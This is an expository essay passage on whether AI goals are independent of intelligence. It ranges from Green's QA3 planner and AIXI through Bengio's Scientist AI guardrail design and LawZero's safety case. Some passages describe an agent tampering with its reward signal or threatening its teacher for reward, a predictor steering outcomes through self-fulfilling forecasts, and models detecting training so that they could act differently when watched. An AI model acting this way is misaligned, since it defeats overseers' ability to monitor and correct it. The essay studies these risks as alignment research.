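Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, described a theorem prover, QA3, that could make plans for a simple robot. His first example has one object, three positions (b, c and d) and three axioms:

- The object is at b in the starting state, $s_1$.
- If the object is at b in some state, pushing it from b to c leads to a state in which it is at c.
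- If the object is at c in some state, pushing it from c to d leads to a state in which it is at d.

The user states a goal by asking whether there is a state in which it holds. These two goals use the same axioms:

$$\exists s\; \mathrm{AT}(\text{object}, c, s) \qquad\qquad \exists s\; \mathrm{AT}(\text{object}, d, s)$$

QA3 answers the first question with $\mathrm{push}(b, c, s_1)$, the state that results from pushing the object from b to c. It answers the second with $\mathrm{push}(c, d, \mathrm{push}(b, c, s_1))$, the state that results from pushing the object from b to c and then from c to d.

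To find the second answer, QA3 assumes the opposite of the goal and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the object is not at d in any state. Then it is not at c in any state, because by the third axiom a push would move it from c to d. By the second axiom, it is not at b in any state either. But by the first axiom, it starts at b. QA3 keeps track of which state each step refers to, so when it reaches the contradiction it has also put together the plan.

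Nothing in the axioms or the rules of proof favours c over d, and the conclusions don't contain an "ought". QA3 proves that two pushes would leave the object at d, which is a fact about the effects of pushing. The robot makes the pushes because its designers built it to carry out the plans it finds. Green's planner needs only the sort of factual question that Yudkowsky thinks is enough for a paperclip maximizer, whereas McCarthy's advice taker needed a doubtful premise about what a person should do.

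QA3 still can't pursue every goal. It couldn't plan to move the object to a fourth position, since no axiom describes a push that ends there, or to keep the object warm, since the axioms don't mention temperature. More axioms would remove both limits. Search time is a limit that is harder to remove. Green had shown that QA3's answers are correct whatever order it tries the steps in, but some orders take much longer than others. A programmer who tunes the order for moving boxes may make the planner slow at everything else.

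A proof can also show that a goal is reachable without showing how to reach it. In another of Green's examples, an automaton takes an action that leads to either b or c, and nobody knows in advance which. One action leads from b to the goal, and a different one leads from c. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but it can only answer that one of two sequences will work. When Green added axioms about testing the automaton's position and acting on the result, QA3 could produce a usable plan: take the first action, check the position, then take the action that leads from there to the goal. The added axioms improved QA3's planning but did not change the goal it was planning for.

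### Reasoning from a goal to a means

QA3's goal is a question about facts. People often seem to start from a goal and reason towards something they can do to achieve it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in "Practical Inference" (1966) that this kind of reasoning has its own logic. *Validity and Practical Reasoning* (1990) describes the general view that reasoning about what to do can be valid in a way that reasoning about facts can't.

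Suppose a health officer wants fewer people to fall ill. She knows that fewer will if the town closes the north well, so she decides to close it. Her reasoning seems sound as planning, but it would be a fallacy as an argument about facts. "Fewer people will fall ill" and "if the well closes, fewer people will fall ill" don't imply that the well will close, since the number might fall for some other reason.

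Kenny explained that ordinary logic keeps us from moving from truths to falsehoods, whereas practical logic keeps us from moving from a satisfactory plan to an unsatisfactory one. A plan is satisfactory for a goal if carrying it out would achieve the goal. The implication therefore has to run backwards, from the conclusion to the starting point. Given the facts, closing the well guarantees fewer cases. When a means is necessary, however, ordinary deduction can handle the inference. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) adapts an example from Aristotle, in which someone who will make a cloak, and must do a certain thing to make it, concludes that he will do that thing.

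Adding a premise can easily invalidate a practical inference of Kenny's kind, though it never invalidates a valid deduction. If the officer also wants everyone to have water nearby, closing the well may no longer be satisfactory, although it still reduces illness. If her only goal is fewer cases of illness, evacuating the town is satisfactory, and so is killing everyone in it. Kenny later accepted a related criticism from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* records that he agreed his logic was "useful only to fairy godmothers" unless it was supplemented by a further logic for describing actions.

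Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, thinks the deductive part of practical reasoning needs no logic beyond ordinary deduction. Kenny and Aune disagree about which rules lead from a goal to a means, but neither offers a rule that supplies the first goal. The officer's reasoning would have been just as good, by either standard, if she had wanted more people to fall ill and decided to keep the well open.

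### What logic can require of a goal

Some logics do place conditions on goals. In "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque represented an agent's beliefs by the set of worlds that it thinks possible. They represented its goals by a smaller set, the worlds it would choose from among these. Anything the agent believes is true in every world it thinks possible, so it is also true in every world it chooses:

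$$\mathrm{BEL}(p) \rightarrow \mathrm{GOAL}(p)$$

This stops an agent from aiming at something it is sure won't happen. Strangely, it also means that an agent who believes the sun will rise tomorrow has the sunrise as a goal, at least in this technical sense.

Side effects are a more serious problem for the definition. Suppose the disease program plans to close the north well and predicts that people will then have to walk farther for water. The longer walks occur in every world it chooses, so they are also a goal under the definition. But the program isn't trying to make anyone walk farther, and it would do nothing to lengthen the walks if they turned out to be short.

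Cohen and Levesque dealt with this by defining a persistent goal as something the agent believes is not yet true, wants to be true later, and won't give up until it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be. If the program learns that a new pipe will bring water to everyone's door, it can stop expecting longer walks and stay committed to closing the well, so the longer walks were not a persistent goal.

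Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff took another approach in "Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture" (1991). In their logic of belief, desire and intention (BDI), an agent can have a possible future as a goal only if it believes that future is open to it. But some of the worlds that represent its goals may match none of the worlds it believes possible, so it doesn't have to adopt every consequence it foresees as a goal. The disease program can believe that closing the well will inevitably mean longer walks, and aim to close the well without aiming at the longer walks.

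Both logics pass the test with different goals. If we replace "fewer cases of fever" with "more paperclips" throughout, and the beliefs about wells with beliefs about wire, every axiom still holds. The axioms forbid certain combinations of beliefs and goals, such as aiming to save a patient while certain that she will die. This limits an agent's goals, but the limit depends on the agent's beliefs and doesn't determine whether the agent would rather save the patient or kill her.

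Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, looks more promising because its sentences are about what an agent ought to do. "Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots" (Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, 2006) proposed that a robot should act only if it can prove the action is permissible under a formal ethical code, with a computer checking the proof. People could then find out what the code implies before any robot acts on it.

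In one example, a hospital robot looks after a patient on life support. A harshly utilitarian code would have the robot turn off the life support so that surgeons could use the patient's organs to save five other people, while a more humane code wouldn't. A theorem prover can work out what follows from either code. It is useful because its methods don't favour either one, and the ethical content comes from the people who write the code.

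A code also usually leaves a great deal undecided. In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, Thomason (2016) says that traditional deontic logic concerns the states an agent should try to stay within. He says this is only a small part of practical reasoning, which also includes planning, choosing actions and carrying them out. A rule against harming patients might stop a robot from turning off life support, but the robot could obey it and still spend its time making paperclips. A code that specified a required action for every situation would determine everything the robot did, but only because the people who wrote it had already made all the choices.

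### AIXI

AIXI reasons very differently from QA3. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) writes that deduction is not part of AIXI's architecture. He treats logic as inductive reasoning in which all the probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1, and suggests that AIXI would learn to reason logically if this helped it collect reward.

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles, numbered from 1 to $m$. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a number $r_k$, the reward. Its choice of action is

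$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might describe the environment. The computer $U$ runs $q$ with the agent's actions as input, and $q$ prints the observations and rewards that would result. As in Solomonoff induction, a program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, and AIXI drops any program whose output doesn't match what has already happened. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last cycle. The alternating sums and maximums average over everything the environment might do, on the assumption that AIXI will choose its best action each time.

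Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and can press a green or a red button. Two programs fit everything it has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80 percent.

| Program | Probability | Reward for green | Reward for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 bits | 20% | 0 | 1 |

The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for green and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for red, so AIXI presses green. If its designers had wanted the last signal to be as low as possible, they could have replaced $r$ in the square brackets with $1 - r$. With the same probabilities, green would then be worth 0.6 and red 0.8, so the agent would press red.

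The reward appears in two places in the formula. The reward in the square brackets is the quantity that AIXI tries to maximise. The reward on the right is part of the data that a program has to predict, so AIXI also learns from experience what produces reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as treating all computable reward functions as hypotheses, along with all computable ways the world might work. At the start, AIXI doesn't know the rules of chess or that its teacher will send +1 for a win.

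Designers can also change what AIXI works towards without editing its formula. If they connect the reward channel to a register of healthy people, AIXI will learn to prevent disease, and if they connect it to a counter in a paperclip factory, AIXI will learn to make paperclips. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent with separate slots for its prior and its utility function, a rule that gives a number to each history of actions and observations. AIXI is the agent with Solomonoff's weights in the first slot and a sum of rewards in the second.

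### Why AIXI wants signals and not diamonds

An AIXI connected to the health register maximises the number it receives from the register. While it is weak, vaccinating people may be the best way to raise this number. If it learns how to edit the register, it will have no reason to prefer vaccination, except that people might notice the editing and stop the rewards. Hutter listed as an open question whether a robot with an AIXI brain would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He thought it probably wouldn't take the equivalent of drugs, because this would kill it and leave it with less reward in the long run. That reason wouldn't apply to tampering with the signal in a way that didn't endanger the robot.

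One might try to fix this by changing the term in square brackets. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward channel with any continuous utility function of its whole history, and prove that an optimal policy still exists. They are partly motivated by the concern that an agent maximising external reward might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. They would like people to be able to specify an agent's utility as a separate module.

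An agent's history consists of its own actions and observations. Suppose we want a world with many large diamonds. One program might predict the agent's camera images by simulating a vault full of diamonds, and another might predict the same images by simulating a screen in front of the camera. Any function of the history has to give both cases the same value, because the histories are identical. The agent could do experiments to find out which program is right, but it would have no reason to care about the answer unless it affected later observations.

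To make AIXI want diamonds, its designers would have to look inside the programs it uses to model the world and count the diamonds there. Hutter says that any ontology AIXI has, meaning its view of what exists, is implicit in these programs. One program might track carbon atoms, another might calculate a quantum field, and a third might be too compressed for a person to interpret. None has to contain a variable for diamonds. The designers would need a rule for recognising diamonds in every program that could turn out to be true, and nobody has such a rule. An inductive reasoner with a fixed model of atoms could count diamonds easily, but the count would be unreliable if the model were wrong.

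Even for goals about histories, designers have to make choices that AIXI's reasoning doesn't determine. Some programs stop printing after a while, and on one interpretation this means the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of everything ending before the reward arrives. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action has a value of 1 and always taking the dangerous one has a value of 2/3.

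Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the safe action's reward to −2 and the dangerous action's to −1. If the agent couldn't die, this would not change which action was better. But death still counts as 0, which is now better than any reward. The safe policy is worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent prefers the policy that is likely to kill it. The facts about the environment are the same, so the agent could not learn how bad it is to die by reasoning further about them.

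### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

For prediction, the choice of the computer $U$ matters less as data accumulate, as we saw for Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the same isn't guaranteed for AIXI. Unlike a predictor, which sees what happens next whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If a mistaken belief about an action stops the agent from trying it, that belief can last forever.

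Leike and Hutter's clearest example is the "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the green button, they choose $U$ so that much of the weight goes to one hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but the agent gets zero reward forever once it does anything else. They call this outcome hell.

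Suppose the hell hypothesis has ten times the weight of all the ordinary ones together, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The ordinary hypotheses predict an average reward of 0.2 for pressing green and 1 for pressing red. The hell hypothesis also predicts 0.2 for green, so the expected reward for green is 0.2. The expected reward for red is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because there is a 10/11 chance that red leads to hell. AIXI therefore presses green. Both kinds of hypothesis predicted what it sees next, so it learns nothing about whether hell exists and presses green again. It would try red only if the reward it expected from green became very low.

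Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior" for an AIXI with a finite lifetime. In this construction, $U$ scrambles the agent's actions with a string of random bits before passing them to the environment. Since the agent does not know how the scrambling works, every sequence of actions looks equally good to it. With a finite lifetime, any policy is optimal for AIXI under some choice of $U$.

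These results undermined the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. But which environments count as simple depends on $U$, so an AIXI built with one choice of $U$ can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still treats AIXI as a theoretical gold standard, but acknowledges that a bad prior can keep it from ever learning to act well. Leike and Hutter mention possible remedies, such as making the agent explore more or giving it optimistic expectations.

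A dogmatic AIXI has mistaken beliefs, but its goal hasn't changed. It presses green because it expects pressing red to reduce its reward, and the square brackets in its formula still contain the same sum of rewards. If someone could convince it that red was safe, it would press red.

### Bennett's argument from embodiment

Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, argues from these results that the orthogonality thesis is false. AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on $U$. Bennett regards $U$ as a kind of body, because it interprets AIXI's software and so determines what the software does. He thinks every agent's intelligence depends on its body in the same way. He also argues that every body suits some goals better than others, and concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent.

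*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) argues that AI researchers have repeated Descartes's mistake about mind and body by imagining a software mind that could be intelligent whatever hardware it ran on. The argument has some merit, since a program that plays chess brilliantly on one processor may do nothing on another.

The step from $U$ to a body is more doubtful. In AIXI's formula, $U$ determines which hypotheses count as simple, so it is part of the agent's prior. It isn't the limbs that AIXI moves or a machine that runs AIXI, which is incomputable. When Leike and Hutter change $U$, they change what the agent expects to happen when it presses red, but the real button works as before. Bennett could reply that a real machine's expectations must come from its physical structure, so in practice a change in one is a change in the other. That seems right, but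 it applies to the agent's goals as much as to its beliefs, and it doesn't show that either determines the other.

Even if intelligence and goals both depend on the body, Bostrom's thesis can still hold, because it requires only some capable agent for each goal, not that every body serve every goal equally well. A ship's hull affects both its speed and the range of cargo it can carry, but we can't work out from its speed whether it is carrying grain or weapons. A robot with a strong gripper may be good at bending wire and bad at giving injections, while one with a fine needle may be the reverse. A builder should take this interaction between bodies and goals into account, but can still choose the needle to make an expert vaccinator or the gripper to make an expert maker of paperclips.

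Bennett defines the thesis he is attacking as the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. If this means that learning about one gives us no information about the other, his argument may well refute it, but Bostrom didn't claim that. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two claims. The stronger is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment, and the weaker is that they are compatible in at least one environment. An argument that certain surroundings or bodies favour certain goals could count against the stronger claim without affecting the weaker one.

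Bennett's formal theory also allows many goals for each body. In the 2024 paper, a body determines which statements and responses are available to a system, and a task specifies which of those responses are correct. A robot that can react to a light by stopping, turning left or turning right might have the task of stopping or the task of turning. Bennett writes that such goal-directedness "is arbitrary", and he assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because unequal probabilities would imply a value judgement by the environment. He adds that a body is already goal-directed to the extent that it limits what a system can do or describe. This supports the view that architecture limits an agent's goals, as QA3's missing word for temperature also illustrates, but it doesn't show that architecture or intelligence determines a single goal.

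### From ideal agents to buildable ones

Armstrong used AIXI to argue for orthogonality. If we can measure progress toward a goal, we can turn the measurement into a reward, and AIXI will pursue it better than almost anything else could. He acknowledged that AIXI can't exist, so he tried to extend the argument to agents that can. He imagined a being with AIXI's unlimited resources and a goal G, which sets out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. A being that intelligent ought to succeed, and if it could, then such a machine is possible even if the being itself could not exist.

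He then listed what someone has to believe in order to deny the thesis. There must be some goal G, of manageable complexity, for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with unlimited resources and goal G would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years, vast resources and full knowledge of AI.
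4. A society with great resources and a strong motive to achieve G could not achieve it.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) would produce an efficient agent with goal G.
7. No evolutionary pressure would produce one.

Armstrong says the later claims all follow from the first and show how strong it is. He finds the fourth especially hard to believe, given what we know about people.

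The list is persuasive for a goal like making paperclips, but its items don't all test the same thing. Armstrong allows the society to be motivated by a threat from some powerful being, in which case its people would pursue G to survive. They would show that intelligent creatures can be good at achieving G, but not that any of them want G for its own sake. Armstrong can answer that the society as a whole is an agent with goal G, because he says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. But someone who doubts the thesis may think that wanting G differs from working for it under threat, particularly in what happens once the threat is gone.

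The argument from an unlimited designer has a similar gap. The designer would build whatever machine accomplished G best, but that machine's own goal might be its designer's approval, or it might follow a long list of instructions and have no particular goal. The best possible machine for some goal might also not be very good. These possibilities seem remote if G is making paperclips. They are less remote if G takes enormous effort to evaluate, although Armstrong's exclusion of goals too complex to use removes the worst cases.

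Agents that people have built provide some evidence. Hutter describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. The agent was the same each time, but a different game supplied the rewards. This is the test from the start of the section, run on a real machine, though every goal was to score well in a small game.

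Approximations of AIXI are also more limited than AIXI in the goals they can pursue. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. AIXI includes every computable environment, but a real machine has to leave most of them out, and which goals it can pursue depends partly on what it leaves out. An agent whose model covers only the last ten observations can learn to eat the nearest dot in Pac-Man. But it couldn't reliably keep a promise to do something a thousand steps later, however large the reward, unless it found a way to leave itself a note.

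Armstrong thinks orthogonality is trivially true for agents with an explicit utility function, but his case for human-level AI doesn't depend on them or on AIXI. He argues separately that the thesis holds for neural networks, evolved programs and other agents without an explicit utility function. One of these arguments starts from a machine that only answers questions.

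## Reasoning systems built to have no goal

Armstrong uses the term "oracle" for a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, such as what a policy would lead to, and answers them accurately. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an AI of roughly human ability that has a goal G. For each action it could take, this second AI asks the oracle what would happen, then takes the action that best achieves G. Together, the two make a superintelligent agent with goal G. The same oracle would work equally well for the paperclip program and the disease program.

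Armstrong was arguing against the view that superintelligent machines would all converge on a few goals, and the view that there are large classes of goals none of them could have. He thinks anyone who holds either view has to say oracles are impossible. That is hard to believe, because any superintelligent agent must be able to predict the results of its own actions. On these views, that ability would exist only in machines with certain goals, and a machine would lose it if its goal changed.

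The argument shows that predictive skill can serve any goal that the smaller AI can have and can ask about. In practice, the smaller AI would need more than predictions about individual plans, because a plan with thirty steps and ten options at each step has $10^{30}$ versions, too many to ask about one at a time. It would have to ask which plan would produce the most paperclips, and the oracle would have to search for the answer. The argument still holds, because this is a factual question, but the oracle is now searching for the best plan, which is most of what an agent does.

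Armstrong also assumes that someone can build the oracle. If learning to predict very well always gave a machine a goal of its own, its answers might serve that goal instead of G whenever the two conflicted.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks people can build such a predictor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI. They define a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but it would be if its trainers artificially gave one class twice the weight of another.

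The design has two main parts. The first is a world model, a neural network that generates theories about what causes what. As in Solomonoff induction, shorter theories get a larger prior. A theory's weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it assigns to the data.

Suppose a town has an outbreak of fever, and the two candidate causes are a contaminated well and a bad batch of milk. The well theory takes three more bits to state, which makes its prior probability eight times smaller, but it makes the recorded pattern of cases sixteen times more likely. The odds are therefore two to one in favour of the well.

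The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. If the well theory gives a 90 percent chance that closing the well will reduce cases this month, and the milk theory gives 15 percent, the answer is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.15, or 65 percent. Ordinary training might have produced a model that relied on one theory and answered 90 or 15 percent. The authors consider relying on one theory a hazard, particularly when two theories fit equally well and only one predicts harm.

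Nobody can calculate the average exactly for more than a handful of theories, so another neural network learns to approximate it. The world model can supply as many simulated training cases as computing power allows. The paper compares this with Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. Real-world data are needed mainly to find the rules.

The training objective measures how far the network's answers are from the probabilities that the prior and the data imply. Only one set of answers gets a perfect score, so more computation should bring the network closer to it. This guarantee holds only in the limit. A real network may never find the best theory, in which case it can't give that theory any weight.

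### Why its designers expect no goals

An agent trained by reward can increase its reward by changing the world. Scientist AI's training compares the network's answers with a fixed dataset and changes only the network's parameters. Training never reinforces an answer because of what people did after reading it. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.

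The designers want every question to have exactly one correct answer, because any freedom in choosing the answer could be used to influence people. A question with an impossible premise has no single correct answer. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, which is 0/0 when B has probability zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. The designers therefore want the system to reject such questions.

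They also argue that the prior disfavors theories with hidden agendas, since ten extra bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would make a theory 1,024 times less probable. But this penalty applies to the theories, and a goal might instead arise in the network that approximates their average. They reply that such a network has limited capacity, so any scheming would make its predictions worse elsewhere. This reply is less convincing, because a good predictor of human affairs has to model people who scheme anyway, and reusing that ability might take very little extra capacity.

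### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero's most substantial publication on the design so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument begins with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place.

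They then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training scores. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If, in every band, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training multiplies this by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because the definitions of $C$ and $R$ already contain most of the argument. The important question is whether the two numbers are small.

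The paper uses a hypothetical mental-health chatbot to suggest that $R$ is tiny. The chatbot could do severe harm only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The authors say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a bad assumption here, because a network that had learned one false rule, such as that gently worded messages are harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes. The authors do require training to include plenty of questions about harm, which would help expose such a rule.

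They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it would concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. Researchers could refute a claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but the authors acknowledge that such searches could never confirm it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the result shows that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. It adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

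LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, either by switching some of the activity off or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence it had been reading at the time. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off some of a model's activity during training, so a model might be able to use this as a sign that it is being trained. A model with a goal could then behave differently when it detected training, though the experiment doesn't show that these models have goals. The 2026 paper's plan is to train Scientist AI from scratch instead of starting with a language model.

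### Choosing what to investigate

Choosing which experiment to do next seems to require a scientist to have preferences. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty when he granted that no reasoner can think about everything. Bengio and colleagues propose ranking experiments by information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. To estimate the gain from a possible experiment, the system would simulate the result many times, each time using a theory drawn from the world model.

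Suppose the well and milk theories are now equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Asking patients their birthdays would give no information. A water test that is right 95 percent of the time, whichever theory is true, would give about 0.71 bits. Giving well water to healthy volunteers might settle the question and give the full bit, so a ranking by information alone would put that experiment first.

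The authors would use the guardrail to remove dangerous or unethical experiments, and people would carry out the rest. Because a system looking for information might tamper with its sources, they also propose excluding such actions from the experiments it can consider. This design seems to keep the ranking from becoming a goal in the dangerous sense. A program that scores a list of experiments and stops has no use for money or laboratories, whereas one that kept working to learn as much as possible would have a use for both. But people still have to decide that the system should study fevers rather than something trivial.

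Choosing what to compute raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the 2026 design, a part called the Explainer generates intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate, like the steps in a proof sketch. If the Explainer never generated "the volunteers will fall ill", the guardrail might approve the experiment, even though no part of the system had the goal of making anyone ill.

### Predictions that change what they predict

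Suppose depositors believe whatever a forecaster says about their bank. If it publishes a 2 percent chance of failure, they leave their money in the bank and the chance really is 2 percent. If it publishes 95 percent, they rush to withdraw and the chance becomes 95 percent. Both forecasts are accurate. In general, a forecast $q$ is consistent with its own effects if

$$q = Q(\text{failure} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q))$$

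where $Q$ is the predictor's probability and "do" means that someone actually publishes the forecast. This equation can have several solutions or none, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one solution to another. There is a further danger if a system is trained for accuracy over a long period, because it could improve its score by making the world more predictable.

The 2025 paper's main remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the predictor's opportunity to steer events through the answer, but the answer may be wrong once people do see it. For example, a forecast of a large epidemic might persuade enough people to stay at home to prevent one. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the predictor take the effects of publication into account. If several forecasts would each be accurate once published, separate code chooses between them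 by an inspectable rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. With that rule, the system as a whole prefers less harmful outcomes, but the preference is outside the predictor.

A predictor might still steer events through its choice of forecasts. The paper gives an example in which a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor could keep the number near 5 by publishing 75 percent whenever the number was below 5 and 25 percent whenever it was above 5.

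The paper excludes this with a condition called consequence invariance. If the prior and the past data give no reason to distinguish left from right, swapping the two should leave the predictor's behaviour unchanged. Any pull towards 5 would then have to come with an equal pull towards −5, and at 0 the forecast would have to be exactly 50 percent. The paper notes that the condition doesn't stop a predictor from keeping the number near 0, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. The condition applies to the training process and not to every predictor along the way, since a half-trained predictor would almost certainly violate it.

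### Predicting agents without being one

Language models learn to predict text written by people, who have goals. In the essay "Simulators" (2022), a writer using the name janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is best understood as a simulator. The characters in its text may have goals, but the simulator need not share them, just as the laws of physics govern a thief's movements without wanting anything stolen. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, also compares Scientist AI to the laws of physics. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

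As a counterpart to Bostrom's thesis, Janus proposed that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. If a prompt contains the start of a chess game between beginners, a good predictor will often continue with a blunder, even if it can also predict a grandmaster's moves. The move reflects the model's estimate of what the players are like, not a goal of its own.

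The account fits the language models of 2022 better than today's assistants, which have had much more training on how to answer and act. It is only partly reassuring even for a pure predictor. Bengio and colleagues agree that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, but they point out that someone can write a goal into the prompt and carry out whatever the model says a person with that goal would do. For example, if the prompt describes a thief and a computer executes the model's text, the result can be an actual theft.

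Scientist AI is supposed to explain what people write rather than continue it. If someone writes that a bridge is safe, its training data record that the person made this claim, and the system treats whether the bridge is safe as a separate question. When asked about the bridge, the system should give the probability that the bridge will hold, whereas a text predictor might answer as a salesman would. This depends on the system learning what "the bridge is safe" means even though most of its data consist of people's claims. The 2026 paper assumes that the system can learn this and proposes to test it.

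A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The commenter's example was a network trained to classify chess moves by quality, which would become a chess player as soon as someone labelled its outputs as moves. Another commenter replied that an agent's outputs are selected to cause an outcome, whatever people do in response, while an oracle's answers depend only on what is true. If someone decided to play the lowest-rated move every time, an honest classifier would give the same ratings as before, but an agent that knew this and wanted to win would give its best move the lowest rating.

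That difference matters less once someone regularly acts on the answers. The 2025 paper explains how to turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and including the new observations in the next question. This is Armstrong's construction with Scientist AI as the oracle, and it would work for a poisoner as well as for a doctor. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, though critics doubt that the approach is technically sound or will be ready in time. In the published design, the guardrail would check each proposed action for harm, and people would have to specify which outcomes count as harmful.

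## Whether beliefs and goals can be told apart

In Armstrong's construction, the oracle holds the knowledge and a separate AI holds the goal, so the two are easy to tell apart. Most reasoners have no such boundary, but the orthogonality thesis still treats an agent's intelligence and its final goals as separate. That makes sense only if there is some way to identify which part of the agent is the goal. The obvious way is to infer the agent's beliefs and desires from its behavior, but more than one combination would usually explain the same behavior.

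### Trading probability for utility

Mira and Theo are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. Mira thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Theo thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but whatever happens to him in the rain matters half as much to him as it would to Mira.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mira's probabilities** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Umbrella | 6 | 4 | 5 |
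| No umbrella | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| **Theo's probabilities** | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Umbrella | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 9 | 3 |

Both of Theo's expected utilities are two-thirds of Mira's, so they both take the umbrella. The same trick works for any decision. For each state of the world $w$, choose a positive number $c(w)$, multiply the state's probability by it, and divide the utility of every action $a$ in that state by it:

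$$P'(w) = \frac{c(w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{v} c(v)\,P(v)} \qquad\qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{c(w)}$$

When Theo multiplies his probabilities by his utilities, $c(w)$ cancels out. Every action's expected utility changes by the same factor, so the best action stays the same.

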